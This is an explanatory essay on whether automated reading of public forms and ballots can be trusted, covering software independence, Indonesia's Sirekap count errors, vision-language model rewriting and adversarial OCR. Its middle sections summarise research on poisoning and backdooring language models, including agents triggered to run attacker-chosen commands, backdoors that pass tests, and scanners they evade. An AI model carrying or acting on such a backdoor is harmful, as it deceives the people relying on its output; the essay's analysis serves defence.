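Here *p₀* is the minimum chance of detection we require. The altered software can be anything, but everything else in *P*, including the staff and the storage of ballots, stays the same and works as it should. A system is therefore software independent only relative to the parts we have decided to trust.

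In one of their examples, voters mark paper ballots and software counts the scans. A trusted official counts the paper in private, compares the two totals, and announces the result or raises an alarm. The system meets the strict test of software independence, since the official would catch any change to the software that altered the result. But the official is still a single point of failure, because a dishonest one could announce any result.

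Whether a system is software independent also depends on which audits are available. An audit that is illegal or too expensive does not count, and a new forensic method could make a system software independent when it wasn't before. The original definition also doesn't require a good chance of detection. If software altered 2% of the scans and an auditor compares one randomly chosen paper ballot with its scan, the auditor has a 2% chance of finding out. That meets the original definition but is too low to trust an election on, so the later version includes *p₀*. In practice, risk-limiting audits address this problem by checking randomly chosen ballots until the evidence is strong enough.

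An audit can detect problems only if someone carries it out. In *Software Independence Revisited*, Rivest and Virza endorse Stark and Wagner's formula that evidence is auditability plus auditing. American federal guidelines adopted software independence in 2021 and extended it to hardware faults, but a voting system can meet that requirement in a state that never examines its paper ballots.

### The German ruling

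The definition of software independence does not specify who must be able to detect the error. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court addressed that question on 3 March 2009. About two million Germans had voted in the 2005 federal election on machines from the Dutch company Nedap that kept no paper record. In 2006 Dutch campaigners had shown that they could quickly replace the program in a Nedap machine used in the Netherlands, and had made one play chess after the company's founder dared them to.

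Two German voters challenged the use of the machines. The court held that elections must be public, so citizens must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting reliably and without specialist knowledge. It held that neither official tests of sample machines nor publication of the source code could replace that check. The court let the 2005 result stand because it had no evidence that the machines had miscounted. It left lawmakers free to allow machines that citizens can check, for example with a paper record.

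Rivest and Wack answer the argument from certification by doubting that experts can establish that software is correct. The court's answer is that citizens should not have to take the experts' word for it. Cryptographic voting systems are software independent, but the court's standard is harder for them to meet because few voters could check them without help. The ruling rests on the German constitution's rules for elections, so it does not directly cover tenders or school funding.

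### The same test for a scanned form

The definition needs only small changes to apply to a ministry that reads forms by machine. The process is *model independent* if an undetected change or error in the model cannot cause an undetectable change or error in the figures that decide each school's money.

The village school wrote 140 on its form, but the model might record 190. If the ministry keeps the paper and lets an independent auditor compare it with the database, the auditor can find the error and officials can correct it, so the process is strongly model independent. If the ministry shreds the paper and keeps the scanned image, people can still catch a misreading, but they have to trust the scanner and whoever stores the images. If it keeps only the number in the database, nobody can tell whether the school wrote 140 or 190.

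Forms are easier to check than votes because they need not be secret. Halderman notes that records which help against tampering, such as backups and receipts, tend to make it harder to keep votes secret. PBS News' *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in U.S. elections* (2026) reports that election-security advocates were criticising Georgia in September 2026 for not fixing a weakness in ballot secrecy. A ministry could publish each school's pupil numbers beside an image of its form, and any parent or head teacher could compare the two. This would satisfy even the German court's standard. A school that gained from an error might keep quiet, but its neighbours could complain.

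In another way, forms are harder to audit than ballots, because each school's grant depends on its own number. A few misread ballots rarely change who wins an election, but one misread form can change a school's grant. If the model misread one of 5,000 forms, an auditor who checks 50 at random has a 1% chance of picking it. The sample is likely to catch a fraud across a whole region, but very unlikely to catch a change that helps a single school.

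As with voting, the definition trusts everything except the model, including the school and whoever stores the paper.

Certification is even less useful for a model than for a voting machine. Rivest and Wack suggested that a vendor whose system depends on its software should have to submit a formal proof that the software is correct. Such a proof would be very hard to write for a voting machine, but correct counting can at least be defined. There is no comparable definition of a handwritten 4 or 9, so a proof could not show that a model reads them correctly.

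## Can someone corrupt the model before it is put to work?

The people who examined American voting machines could at least read the source code, the text that programmers write. But reading source code does not settle what a program does, because another program, called a compiler, first translates it into instructions for the machine. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had explained this two decades earlier in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), his lecture on receiving computing's Turing Award. He described a compiler he had altered so that it added a secret password to the login program as it translated, although the source code of both programs looked clean.

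Thompson concluded in his lecture that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Since almost nobody creates all their own code, he suggested that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote it. eWeek noted in 2004 that people were still citing the lecture in debates about computer voting. A later doctoral dissertation describes a countermeasure for compilers, according to an annotated copy of the lecture.

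Models make the problem worse, because reading the source code reveals even less. The program that trains a model may be short and public, but nobody can tell from it how the model will read a smudged 4. That depends on the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that nobody can check weights one entry at a time or roll them back to a clean state.

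Anyone who influenced those numbers could in principle have influenced how the model reads the ministry's forms. For the school forms, the list of those people might look like this.

| Who | What they can change | Nearest equivalent in the old office |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of web pages and other public text | A tiny part of what a general model learns from | None, since strangers could not reach the ledger |
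| Labellers, who type the correct reading beside sample forms | What the model treats as a correct reading | The colleague who trains new clerks |
| The developer's staff | The data, the training program and the finished weights | Someone who trained every clerk in the country |
| A contractor who trains the model further on the ministry's forms | How it reads those forms | The district office's own trainer |
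| Whoever converts or hosts the model | The file that actually runs | None |
| Whoever ships updates | The whole model, after the ministry has tested it | A manager who replaces all the clerks overnight |

INSS (2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, covers similar routes into training data, including public datasets, Wikipedia, insiders and hired labellers.

The ministry knew its 200 clerks by name and could discipline them. It will never meet most of the people in the table, and there may be far more than 200 of them. Anyone who defends the trust argument by counting only the ministry's five technicians leaves these people out. But most of them can change very little, and a stranger who writes a web page does not know that a ministry will use the model to read forms. How much they matter depends on how much one of them could achieve, which researchers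 have begun to measure.

### How much poisoned data does it take?

An attacker can corrupt a model by slipping chosen examples into its training data, which is called data poisoning. Poisoning can make a model less accurate. *Data poisoning*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, cites a 2025 study in Nature Medicine in which replacing 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation made models more likely to repeat medical errors. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. A form reader with a backdoor would misread forms that contain the trigger and read all others correctly.

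Researchers used to assume that a poisoner had to control a fixed share of the training data. That would make large models fairly safe, because a fixed share of an enormous collection is also enormous. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and used proportionally more text for the larger ones. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, intending to make the model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input.

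One hundred documents were not enough for any model, but 250 worked at every size. For the largest models, those 250 made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task. There the backdoor made a model answer harmful questions it would otherwise refuse, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

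Doubling the number of clerks at the ministry halves the share of forms each corrupt clerk handles, but doubling the clean data in these experiments did not weaken the poison in the same way.

The results are limited because gibberish is easy to teach and does little harm, and because the researchers did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into a usable product. In a related experiment, continued training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argued that poisoners were limited mainly by the difficulty of getting their documents into a training set at all, rather than by the number they needed.

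*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) directly tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, with up to 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose.

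The backdoor survived the clean training and was stronger in larger models. When the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request, the largest model ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 13.1% for the smallest. With a rare trigger that an attacker would have to insert, the largest model did so on 10.5%. Without a trigger, the models produced the command in at most 0.06% of samples. They also did about as well as unpoisoned models on tests of ability, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

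But 0.1% of that training text is about half a million documents, far more than 250. In a single training run with the rare trigger, the largest model ran the command on only 1.4% of requests after training on 2,500 poisoned documents. So it seems to take much more poison to make a model act than to make it produce gibberish, at least with this method. The models were also far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves.

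Other evidence on whether backdoors survive further training is mixed. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a clean later stage of training switched off a backdoor that the researchers had planted during earlier fine-tuning. A ministry therefore can't be sure whether further training will remove a backdoor.

### Why testing cannot rule a backdoor out

Suppose a backdoor affects one form in a billion, and the ministry tests the model on 10,000 forms chosen at random. The chance that the test includes an affected form is about one in 100,000. Searching for suspicious behaviour might work much better than picking forms at random, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some backdoors even a clever search would fail.

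In one example, a bank hires a company to train a model to approve or refuse loans. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it get the decision it wants on any application by slightly changing a few details. It could then sell this service to applicants. The bank tests the model on past applications and finds nothing wrong.

In the proof, a backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure can distinguish the corrupted model from one that an honest company trained. "Efficient" means the work does not grow explosively with the size of the problem. The researchers proved two versions of the result, which differ in what the bank can inspect.

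In the *black-box* version, the bank can query the model but cannot look inside it. This version works for any model, and it assumes that nobody can forge a secure digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. Under that assumption, nobody without the key could feasibly find an application on which the corrupted and original models disagree. Even someone who had seen corrupted applications could not use them to make a new one. More training might not remove the backdoor, because the researchers showed that such backdoors can be built to survive it.

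In the *white-box* version, the bank cannot detect the tampering even if it examines the weights and all the training data. This result is much stronger, but the proof covers only two simple kinds of model, both of which fix part of their structure at random before they learn. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Inspecting the training data would reveal nothing because the dishonest company uses the agreed data and training method and tampers only with the random numbers.

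These results show that passing its tests does not, in general, prove that a model has no backdoor. They do not show that anyone has hidden such a backdoor in a commercial document reader. The black-box proof does not cover an examiner who can inspect the model's internals, and the white-box proof does not cover large language models.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison the training data is less able to hide a backdoor. The attacker chooses a secret rule for what counts as a trigger and labels the poisoned examples to match. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the poisoning will not work. Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit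 this argument.

However, the defender needs the weights and examples of the trigger, and a ministry that suspects nothing has no such examples. Kaneko notes that they usually come from deliberate attack exercises or investigations after an incident. Still, the result means that, of the people in the table above, a stranger who supplies data cannot get the mathematical protection that Goldwasser and colleagues describe, while a developer who controls the training might.

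### Losing control of the training data

In exam marking, for example, the choice of system changes who is on that list. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for Ofqual, England's exams regulator, compares four ways to mark written answers automatically.

| Marking system | Can its builders list all the training data? | Do they control that data? |
|---|---|---|
| A scorer that uses features its designers chose, trained on answers marked by people | Yes | Fully |
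| A neural network trained from scratch on marked answers | Yes | Fully |
| A general language model fine-tuned on marked answers | No | Only the marked answers |
| A general language model given a mark scheme | No | No |

An exam board that builds its own scorer can keep a record of every training answer and who marked it. If it instead gives a mark scheme to a general language model, it controls the instructions but not what the model learned beforehand. General models are attractive for their cost and flexibility. Exam papers rarely reuse questions, so a board seldom has enough marked answers to train a separate scorer for each one.

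Williamson makes the comparison to discuss bias and transparency, not tampering. Controlling the data does not make a purpose-built scorer safe. Its small training set is an easier target for an insider who knows which exam it will mark, whereas someone poisoning a general model would have to guess how an exam board might use it. The board can, however, investigate its own insiders more readily than the countless people whose web pages a general model is trained on, whom it has no way to investigate.

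For now, Ofqual does not allow AI alone to decide a student's mark. According to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, the regulatory approach "remains the same" in Ofqual's update to the 2024 policy.

### What the defences can establish

Records of where training data came from let investigators trace a bad example to its supplier, but they don't show that the other examples are harmless. Developers can also filter the data, but Hu and colleagues warn that a filter would have to catch almost every poisoned document, because so few are needed to corrupt a model. If a vendor won't name the model it started from, researchers can sometimes identify it from the weights of the vendor's model, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

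A developer can digitally sign a model file so that a ministry can check that it has the file the developer released, unaltered. This would stop someone from swapping the file on its way to the ministry, but it would not help if the developer's own model were corrupt. It also leaves a gap when another company compresses the model to run on cheaper computers, as often happens. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) explains that a company's signature on the compressed file proves who released it, but not that it faithfully matches the original. Anyone with the original and a full record of the conversion can repeat it and compare the results. If the ministry uses a model over the internet, it has no file to check, so it must trust the host not to change the model.

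Repeating the whole training would establish more, namely that the declared data and method produced this model, but few ministries could afford to do that for a large model. Cryptographers have designed proofs that a developer could supply instead. *Training Witnesses* (2026) says the earlier ones require heavy computation, and some work only for tiny models. It proposes a method based on random checks that needs less computation and can also show that a developer did *not* use particular data. Goldwasser and colleagues add that such a proof must cover the random numbers used in training, since their white-box backdoor is hidden there. They also point out that checking works best when the customer already knows the training method and is only renting computing power. A ministry that hires a company for its expertise has no method of its own to check against.

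Behavioural tests show how a model handles the inputs it is tested on. They are good at finding accidental faults, but *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) notes that tests on ordinary inputs do not find behaviour that training has tied to a trigger.

Researchers have therefore built scanners that look for the backdoor itself. Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models without knowing the trigger in advance, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). That is impressive, but 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. The scanner relies on models reproducing poisoned text that they have memorised. When *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that premise on a different backdoor, only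 one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) identified part of the trigger from the weights alone in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, without running the models. The models were small, and Khilar found that an attacker who knows the method can train a model to evade it. If a scan finds a backdoor, the ministry has good reason to reject the model, but a clean scan does not show that the model is safe.

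Hu and colleagues conclude that, because nobody can guarantee clean data, it is more practical to check what the model does before its actions take effect. For school forms, that means comparing the model's figures with the paper forms, the same check that software independence relies on. It works whether a backdoor, a bad update or a smudge caused the wrong figure.

### Has it happened?

No source found so far documents a planted backdoor in a model that a government, exam board or election office was using. The clearest recent incident involved malware packaged with a model rather than corrupted weights. In May 2026, according to Vectra AI, the security company HiddenLayer found the malware in the top-trending model repository on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The malware could attack the computer of anyone who ran it.

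The lack of cases is only weak evidence of safety, because a well-made backdoor would look like an occasional misreading, which few offices would investigate. It may also mean that attackers have easier options. Someone who can get a victim to run malicious code doesn't need to corrupt a model's training, and someone who wants to change a single school's figure can try to mislead the model with the form itself.

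## How does automated reading go wrong when nobody is attacking it?

Indonesia's general election of 14 February 2024 produced thousands of wrong figures without anyone tampering with them. About 204 million people were due to vote at more than 820,000 polling stations. Officials at each station counted the ballots by hand and wrote the totals on a large paper form. The election commission (KPU) published its software's readings together with photographs of the forms, so anyone could see the errors.

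In the 2019 election, workers typed the totals into a computer system. For 2024, the commission replaced the typing with a phone app called Sirekap, short for "electronic recapitulation system". Officials photographed the form, the app read the handwritten numbers by OCR, and the figures went online (Anindya, 2024, *Indonesia rushed out a vote-counting app for this year's election*). The commission had promised a smoother and more transparent count.

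Within hours, polling staff posted screenshots of mistakes. At one station in West Java, Prabowo Subianto, the leading presidential candidate, had won 62 votes, but the site credited him with nearly 900 more. The average station had about 250 voters.

### Why the wrong numbers went online

The commission's expert witness, IT professor Marsudi Wahyu Kisworo, later gave the Constitutional Court of Indonesia three causes of Sirekap's problems, according to the court's *IT Expert Reveals Three Sources of Sirekap Issues* (2024). People write digits differently. For example, some leave the top of a 4 open and others close it. Officials photographed the forms with their own phones, so image quality varied. Some forms also had folds, which the software could misread. The developers had trained Sirekap on handwriting they collected themselves and on MNIST, a standard research collection of digits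 written by Americans.

Simple checks could have caught some of these misreadings before the public saw them. Ted Hilbert, who heads an Indonesian constitutional rights group, told Anindya that the app lacked basic safeguards, such as rejecting a total larger than the number of registered voters. That check would have stopped the extra 900 votes, but not the 62 misread as an 82. Adding up the candidates' votes and comparing the sum with the form's total would usually catch that kind of error.

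The polling officials had just counted the ballots and knew the right numbers. They could flag a wrong figure on the Sirekap website but had no authority to correct it, commissioner Betty Epsilon Idroos said, according to Jakarta Globe's *Technical issues cause discrepancies in vote counting machine data* (2024). The commission's regional and city offices made the corrections, and Hilbert said that many came only after a mistake had spread on social media.

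The trust argument supports this restriction, since anyone who can correct a figure can also falsify it, but the restriction left the people best placed to notice a mistake unable to fix it.

### How many stations?

Counts of the stations with conversion errors differ widely. On 15 February the commission's chair, Hasyim Asy'ari, put the number at 2,325, according to Rumah Pemilu's *KPU Acknowledges Mistake in Sirekap Data Conversion* (2024). About 359,000 stations had reported by then. Four days later the commission gave 1,223 for the presidential election, or 0.2% of the 586,646 stations that had reported. The number may have fallen because the commission had corrected some errors in the meantime. For the legislative election, Jakarta Globe gives 4,167 stations, while Anindya gives "more than 1,500".

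Outside monitors found more errors. Kawal Pemilu, a volunteer group that checks the count, documented 7,681 discrepancies. JagaSuara, another monitoring group, reported on 2 April that it had found errors in the presidential figures at about 19,000 polling stations and that the commission had not yet corrected 16,095 of them, according to Rumah Pemilu's *JagaSuara 2024 Finds Sirekap Counting Errors in 19 Thousand TPS* (2024).

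None of these figures was the official result, which officials tabulated manually in a series of meetings from the districts to the national level. The commission's head of IT infrastructure testified that Sirekap supplied the initial data for these meetings, although the meetings' decisions were final.

The monitors could find the errors because the commission published photographs of the forms as well as the readings. On 17 February the election supervisory agency, Bawaslu, suggested that the commission temporarily stop showing the vote figures but continue uploading the forms, according to VOI's *KPU Affirms Sirekap Is Not Closed To The Public* (2024). That would have removed the misleading figures while still letting monitors check the forms. The commission kept the figures up until 5 March, when it took down the chart of preliminary results, as Suhenda reported in *KPU credibility crumbles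 amid vote count fiasco* (2024). It stopped updating the preliminary results the next day, with data from less than 80% of stations.

### "We cannot accuse the software of cheating"

Sirekap was central to the cases that both losing presidential candidates took to the Constitutional Court. Hairul Anas Suaidi, a witness for one of the candidates, had built a program that repeatedly copied the site's figures and checked them for consistency. He reported discrepancies of 23 to 28 million votes on 1 April and suspected that someone had turned invalid votes into valid ones, according to the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Ganjar-Mahfud Witnesses Reveal Vote Inflation on Sirekap* (2024).

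Marsudi answered that OCR is a mature but imperfect technology, and that "we cannot accuse the software of cheating". He added that Sirekap had no legal effect on the result, and that in future somebody should verify the figures before publication. On 22 April the court rejected both cases for lack of evidence of fraud. It also said the commission needed to improve Sirekap and have an independent body audit it before using it again.

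Neither Hairul nor Marsudi established whether anyone tampered with the figures. Hairul's checks could show that numbers did not add up, but a misread digit can cause that as easily as a falsified one. Marsudi showed that bad handwriting and poor photographs could explain the errors, but someone who had altered the figures on purpose would offer the same explanation.

His accuracy figures are also hard to interpret. He said that the software was 99% accurate but reached at most 93% in practice, and it is unclear from the court's account whether these figures refer to digits, numbers or whole forms. If each of the three candidates' totals had a 7% chance of being wrong, about one form in five would contain an error (1 − 0.93³). JagaSuara found errors at about 3% of the stations on the site. Either officials corrected most of the mistakes before JagaSuara looked, or the 93% refers to something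 other than candidates' totals.

### Random errors and one-sided errors

Even a clear accuracy figure doesn't show the direction of the errors, which affects how much harm they do. Suppose software reads a million fields with 99.5% accuracy, so it misreads 5,000, and each error changes a candidate's total by one vote. If each error is as likely to add a vote as to remove one, most of them cancel out, and the net effect is typically about 70 votes, roughly the square root of the number of errors. If all the errors go the same way, the net effect is 5,000 votes.

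Even a slight bias in the errors matters. If 60% of 5,000 errors add a vote for a candidate and 40% remove one, the candidate gains 1,000 votes. A split of 51% to 49% still gives a gain of 100, which is more than chance would usually produce. The difference widens as more fields are read, because the net effect of biased errors grows in proportion to the number of fields, while that of random errors grows only with its square root.

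JagaSuara's tallies for Indonesia's three presidential tickets show errors in both directions.

| Ticket | Readings too high | Votes added | Readings too low | Votes removed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anies–Muhaimin | 3,624 | 493,276 | 4,272 | 78,740 | +414,536 |
| Prabowo–Gibran | 3,948 | 472,155 | 6,806 | 329,680 | +142,475 |
| Ganjar–Mahfud | 3,460 | 394,990 | 2,723 | 32,757 | +362,233 |

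Rumah Pemilu gives the net change for Anies and Muhaimin as 324,536, which doesn't match the difference between the votes added and removed, so one of its figures for this ticket must be wrong.

The software read the first two tickets too low more often than too high, but they still gained votes because the errors that added votes were much larger. For Ganjar and Mahfud, the average reading that was too high added about 114 votes, while the average reading that was too low removed about 12. JagaSuara's Reza Lesmana called the errors random because every ticket gained, but random errors of similar size would have largely cancelled out.

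Arithmetic probably explains much of this. A ticket with 20 votes at a station can lose at most 20 through a misreading, but it can gain hundreds if the software takes a stray mark for a leading digit. The ticket with the most votes can lose the most, and the average downward error was largest for Prabowo, who won by a landslide. So software that reads every candidate's tally the same way can still inflate their totals, and it inflates small totals proportionally more.

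The pattern is also evidence against the errors having been designed to help Prabowo, the winner, because Ganjar, who came last, gained more than twice as many votes from them. A smaller fraud could still have been hidden among the errors. Suhenda describes suspicion over the Indonesian Solidarity Party, a minor party that gained more than 230,000 votes on Sirekap in three days. With thousands of misreadings on the site, the public could not easily tell whether such a jump came from fraud, a software error or ordinary late results.

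The errors were far too small to change who became president, but they would matter more in a close race for a local seat. Even random errors do not cancel out in school grants, because each school's money depends on its own form.

### What became of Sirekap

By May 2024 the commission was planning to use Sirekap again in that year's regional elections. It later issued Decision 1763/2024, a technical guide to the electronic recapitulation app for the elections of governors, regents and mayors. The Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *Putusan Nomor 184/PUU-XXIV/2026* (2026) lists this decision among those a citizen was challenging. The citizen argued that hand arithmetic is open to everyone, unlike a computer's. No source found so far reports an independent audit of the app before the regional elections.

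Indonesia's lawmakers are revising the election law and aim to finish by March 2027. In October 2026 parliament's working committee planned to discuss letting voters mark paper ballots by hand while machines count them (Ilham, 2026, *Panja RUU Pemilu Bakal Bahas Sistem E-Accounting*). In November one lawmaker, Muhammad Khozin, argued that improving Sirekap was more urgent than electronic voting. He feared that conventional fraud would turn into digital fraud, and he wants officials to compare the digital records with the manual ones (Faisol, 2026, *Anggota DPR Nilai E-rekap Lebih Mendesak Ketimbang E-Voting di RUU Pemilu*).

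### Confusing shapes and inventing text

Marsudi told the court that Sirekap's OCR "is not a human that can predict things". It matched shapes to the digits in its training data, so it typically mistook one shape for another, such as a closed 4 for a 9. Vision-language models do predict, combining what is in the image with what usually comes next in text. This helps them read faded or blurred pages, but it can also lead them to write words that are not on the page.

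*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of mistake. The first is misrecognising a letter, such as reading a damaged "e" as a "c". The second is inventing text, which researchers call hallucination, such as writing a word that fits the sentence but has no visual basis on the page.

One study compared 17 programs on 175 pages from the archives of Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985, mostly typewritten reports copied from poor microfilm. The model that did best on a typical page, a version of Qwen 3.6, had a median error rate of 1.7% of characters, compared with 11.9% for Tesseract, a widely used older program. But Qwen failed badly on a few pages, which raised its average error rate to 11.2%, slightly worse than the 10.2% average of docTR, another older program.

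The failures that inflate the average error rate are fairly easy to notice, since a model may skip much of a page or repeat itself endlessly. Invented text is harder to spot because it can change a name or a date while barely affecting the error rate. In an archive used to investigate human rights abuses, a wrong name matters more than many misspellings. Where the researchers could write the instructions themselves, they told the models not to correct spelling or invent missing text. Some models corrected the spelling anyway, and did so inconsistently.

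*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) measured how often models replace the text on a page with more likely text. The team changed about 5% of the characters in 1,455 pages of ordinary English, Chinese and Korean text, then gave clear images of the pages to 15 systems. A faithful reader would copy the errors. The systems differed widely in how often they restored the original spelling of English words with scrambled letters.

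| System | Scrambled English words restored |
|---|---|
| Older OCR (Tesseract and docTR) | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27.4% |
| olmOCR-2-7B, a model built for documents | 58.6% |

The altered words also led to more errors in the words around them. One model made 7.3 times as many errors on the unaltered words as it had on clean pages, and the two older programs made 1.2 to 2.7 times as many. Tests on clean pages would miss these errors, because a model that tends to output correct spelling does well when the spelling is correct.

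Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found something similar in printed Ancient Greek and Arabic. When they altered characters in the text, all five vision-language models they tested departed further from what was on the page than either of the two older systems did.

The zero for Gemini 3 Flash shows that rewriting is not inevitable, and many of the other models were small. The benchmark also altered words, so it does not show how often a model would change a number. Digits usually give a model less to guess from than spelling does, but a form contains some clues, such as last year's figure or a column that should add up to the total at the bottom. A model that silently changed a total to make it add up would remove the evidence that someone had made a mistake or cheated.

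Plausible errors are also harder for people to catch. A clerk who would question a report of 1,400 pupils in a village that has 140 would probably not question a report of 150.

### The scanner that changed numbers

A wrong digit can enter a document before any software tries to read it. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel found that some Xerox machines were altering numbers in the documents they scanned. On a scan of a building plan, three rooms of different sizes were all labelled 14.13 square metres.

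Some Xerox machines changed digits in scanned documents because of their compression software, not OCR. To keep files small, the software looked for patches of the page that resembled each other, stored one, and reused it in place of the others. At small sizes, a 6 could look enough like an 8 for the software to swap them. The replacement was as sharp as the original, so nothing about the scan looked wrong. Xerox released a software fix.

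A ministry that had kept only scans of its school forms could not have found such an error, because the database would have matched the faulty scans.

### Why confidence scores miss confident mistakes

Many programs that read documents also give each reading a confidence score. Offices can save work by accepting the high-scoring readings and sending only the low-scoring ones to a person. This works only if wrong readings get lower scores than correct ones.

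A model's confidence scores may not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about images. Every answer scored at least 0.9, with an average of 0.999, but only 55.6% were right. Any cutoff at or below 0.9 would have let through every wrong answer. The way the researchers calculated the scores from short answers may account for some of this, and the task was not reading forms. They also found that no single cutoff worked across different tasks.

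A confidence score reflects how strongly the model prefers its answer to the alternatives, not how well the page supports that answer. A model that changes a misspelled word to the correct one may still give its answer a high score, because the correct word is so common. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026) point out in *VL-Calibration* that a single score also mixes errors in seeing the image with errors in reasoning about it. They trained models to score the two separately, which made the scores more accurate on 13 benchmarks.

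Suppose the office with the million fields sends the 2% of readings the software is least confident about, or 20,000, to people who check them perfectly. If all 5,000 errors are among them, the office catches every one. If the software is confident about half of its errors, 2,500 go into the database, and the confidence scores don't show which ones they are.

Another approach is to check the reading against the page. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), a method for financial documents, runs separate OCR software over the page and searches the output for the value that the vision-language model reported. A value that appears nowhere is probably a mistake, and one that appears several times may have been taken from the wrong place. The method recalculates the confidence score from these results. This should be good at catching invented text. It would help less with characters that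 look alike, because if both programs read a closed 4 as a 9, the OCR output will contain the same wrong number.

### Ten counties check signatures

Software that only has to decide whether two pieces of writing match can also make mistakes that lean one way. In 2024 North Carolina tried out software that compared the signatures on postal ballots with those in voters' records. Under *Numbered Memo 2024-04* (Brinson Bell, 2024), the state's instructions to the ten participating counties, a county had to accept a signature without further review if the software found a match. Otherwise, the county's election board compared the signatures by eye, and could reject one only if it differed from every signature on file in several obvious ways that had no reasonable explanation. The trial did not affect which votes counted.

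The software failed to match 239 of 2,235 signatures, about 11%, according to Carolina Public Press, which drew on the state's report to lawmakers. Human reviewers then matched all but six. If the software had made the final decision, it would have rejected 233 signatures that reviewers accepted.

These mistakes affected some groups of voters more than others. In Rowan County the software flagged 24 of 308 ballots, and those 24 voters had an average age of 67. The county's elections director said their handwriting still resembled the signatures on file but had become shakier or more slanted. The software also had trouble comparing ink signatures with ones made on electronic pads at the state's driver licence offices. If older people vote differently from younger ones, such errors can favour one side even though nobody intended it.

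The trial also measured only one kind of mistake. Counties had to accept every match, so nobody checked whether any of the 1,996 signatures the software approved were forgeries. The state's election board set a single sensitivity for the software in all ten counties. A looser setting would have flagged fewer older voters but made it easier for a forged signature to pass, and the trial's figures cannot show how much easier.

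## Can a page be read one way by people and another way by the machine?

Someone who knows that software can misread a folded form may try to cause a misreading on purpose. Researchers use the term "adversarial example" for an input changed so that a model misreads it while people read it correctly. The change may be slightly different shades in some pixels of a scanned image, or it may be hidden in something ordinary, such as a watermark.

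Faint changes to a page can matter because a model finds the most likely reading by combining the brightness values of thousands of dots. Random specks of dirt push the result in different directions and mostly cancel out. But someone who can examine the inside of the model can work out how changing each dot affects the result, then change thousands of dots slightly so that they all push it towards the same wrong reading.

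If a clerk also reads the page, the trick achieves little, because the clerk still sees 140. It matters most where the model's output goes straight into a database and nobody compares it with the page, which is the arrangement the trust argument supports. The trick also creates an opportunity for people left out of that argument, such as schools, bidders and exam candidates, who may have no access to the ministry's software but supply the pages it reads.

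### Words that came out as their opposites

In *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*, Song and Shmatikov (2018) tested this on Tesseract, an older OCR program. They chose 120 pairs of words with opposite meanings and similar spellings, such as "hire" and "fire", and altered an image of one word so that Tesseract would read the other. This worked for more than 90% of the words in most of the 16 fonts they tried.

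They then altered a few words in whole pages of Hillary Clinton's published emails. One message welcomed an American decision to increase the number of troops in Afghanistan, but in Tesseract's output the decision was to decrease it. In another, a request for 5 minutes of Clinton's time became a request for 50, and the date of a dinner changed. Software that checks whether a text makes sense would struggle to catch changes like these last two, because the new time and date are as plausible as the originals.

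An attacker has even more freedom when the text goes to another program and no person reads it, because the words need not form good sentences. Song and Shmatikov gave Tesseract's output to a program that judged whether film reviews were favourable. They used only reviews for which they already knew that changing words could change the program's verdict. The program classified all the original reviews correctly, but it got only 5% right when it worked from Tesseract's reading of the altered images.

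The attack had severe limits. It required complete knowledge of Tesseract, which is easy to get because the program is free and open. How Tesseract reads a word depends on the words around it, so an altered word did not work when pasted into a different page. The altered images also did not work on other OCR programs, or even on Tesseract's older version. One rival program turned every pixel fully black or fully white before reading, which removed almost all the alteration.

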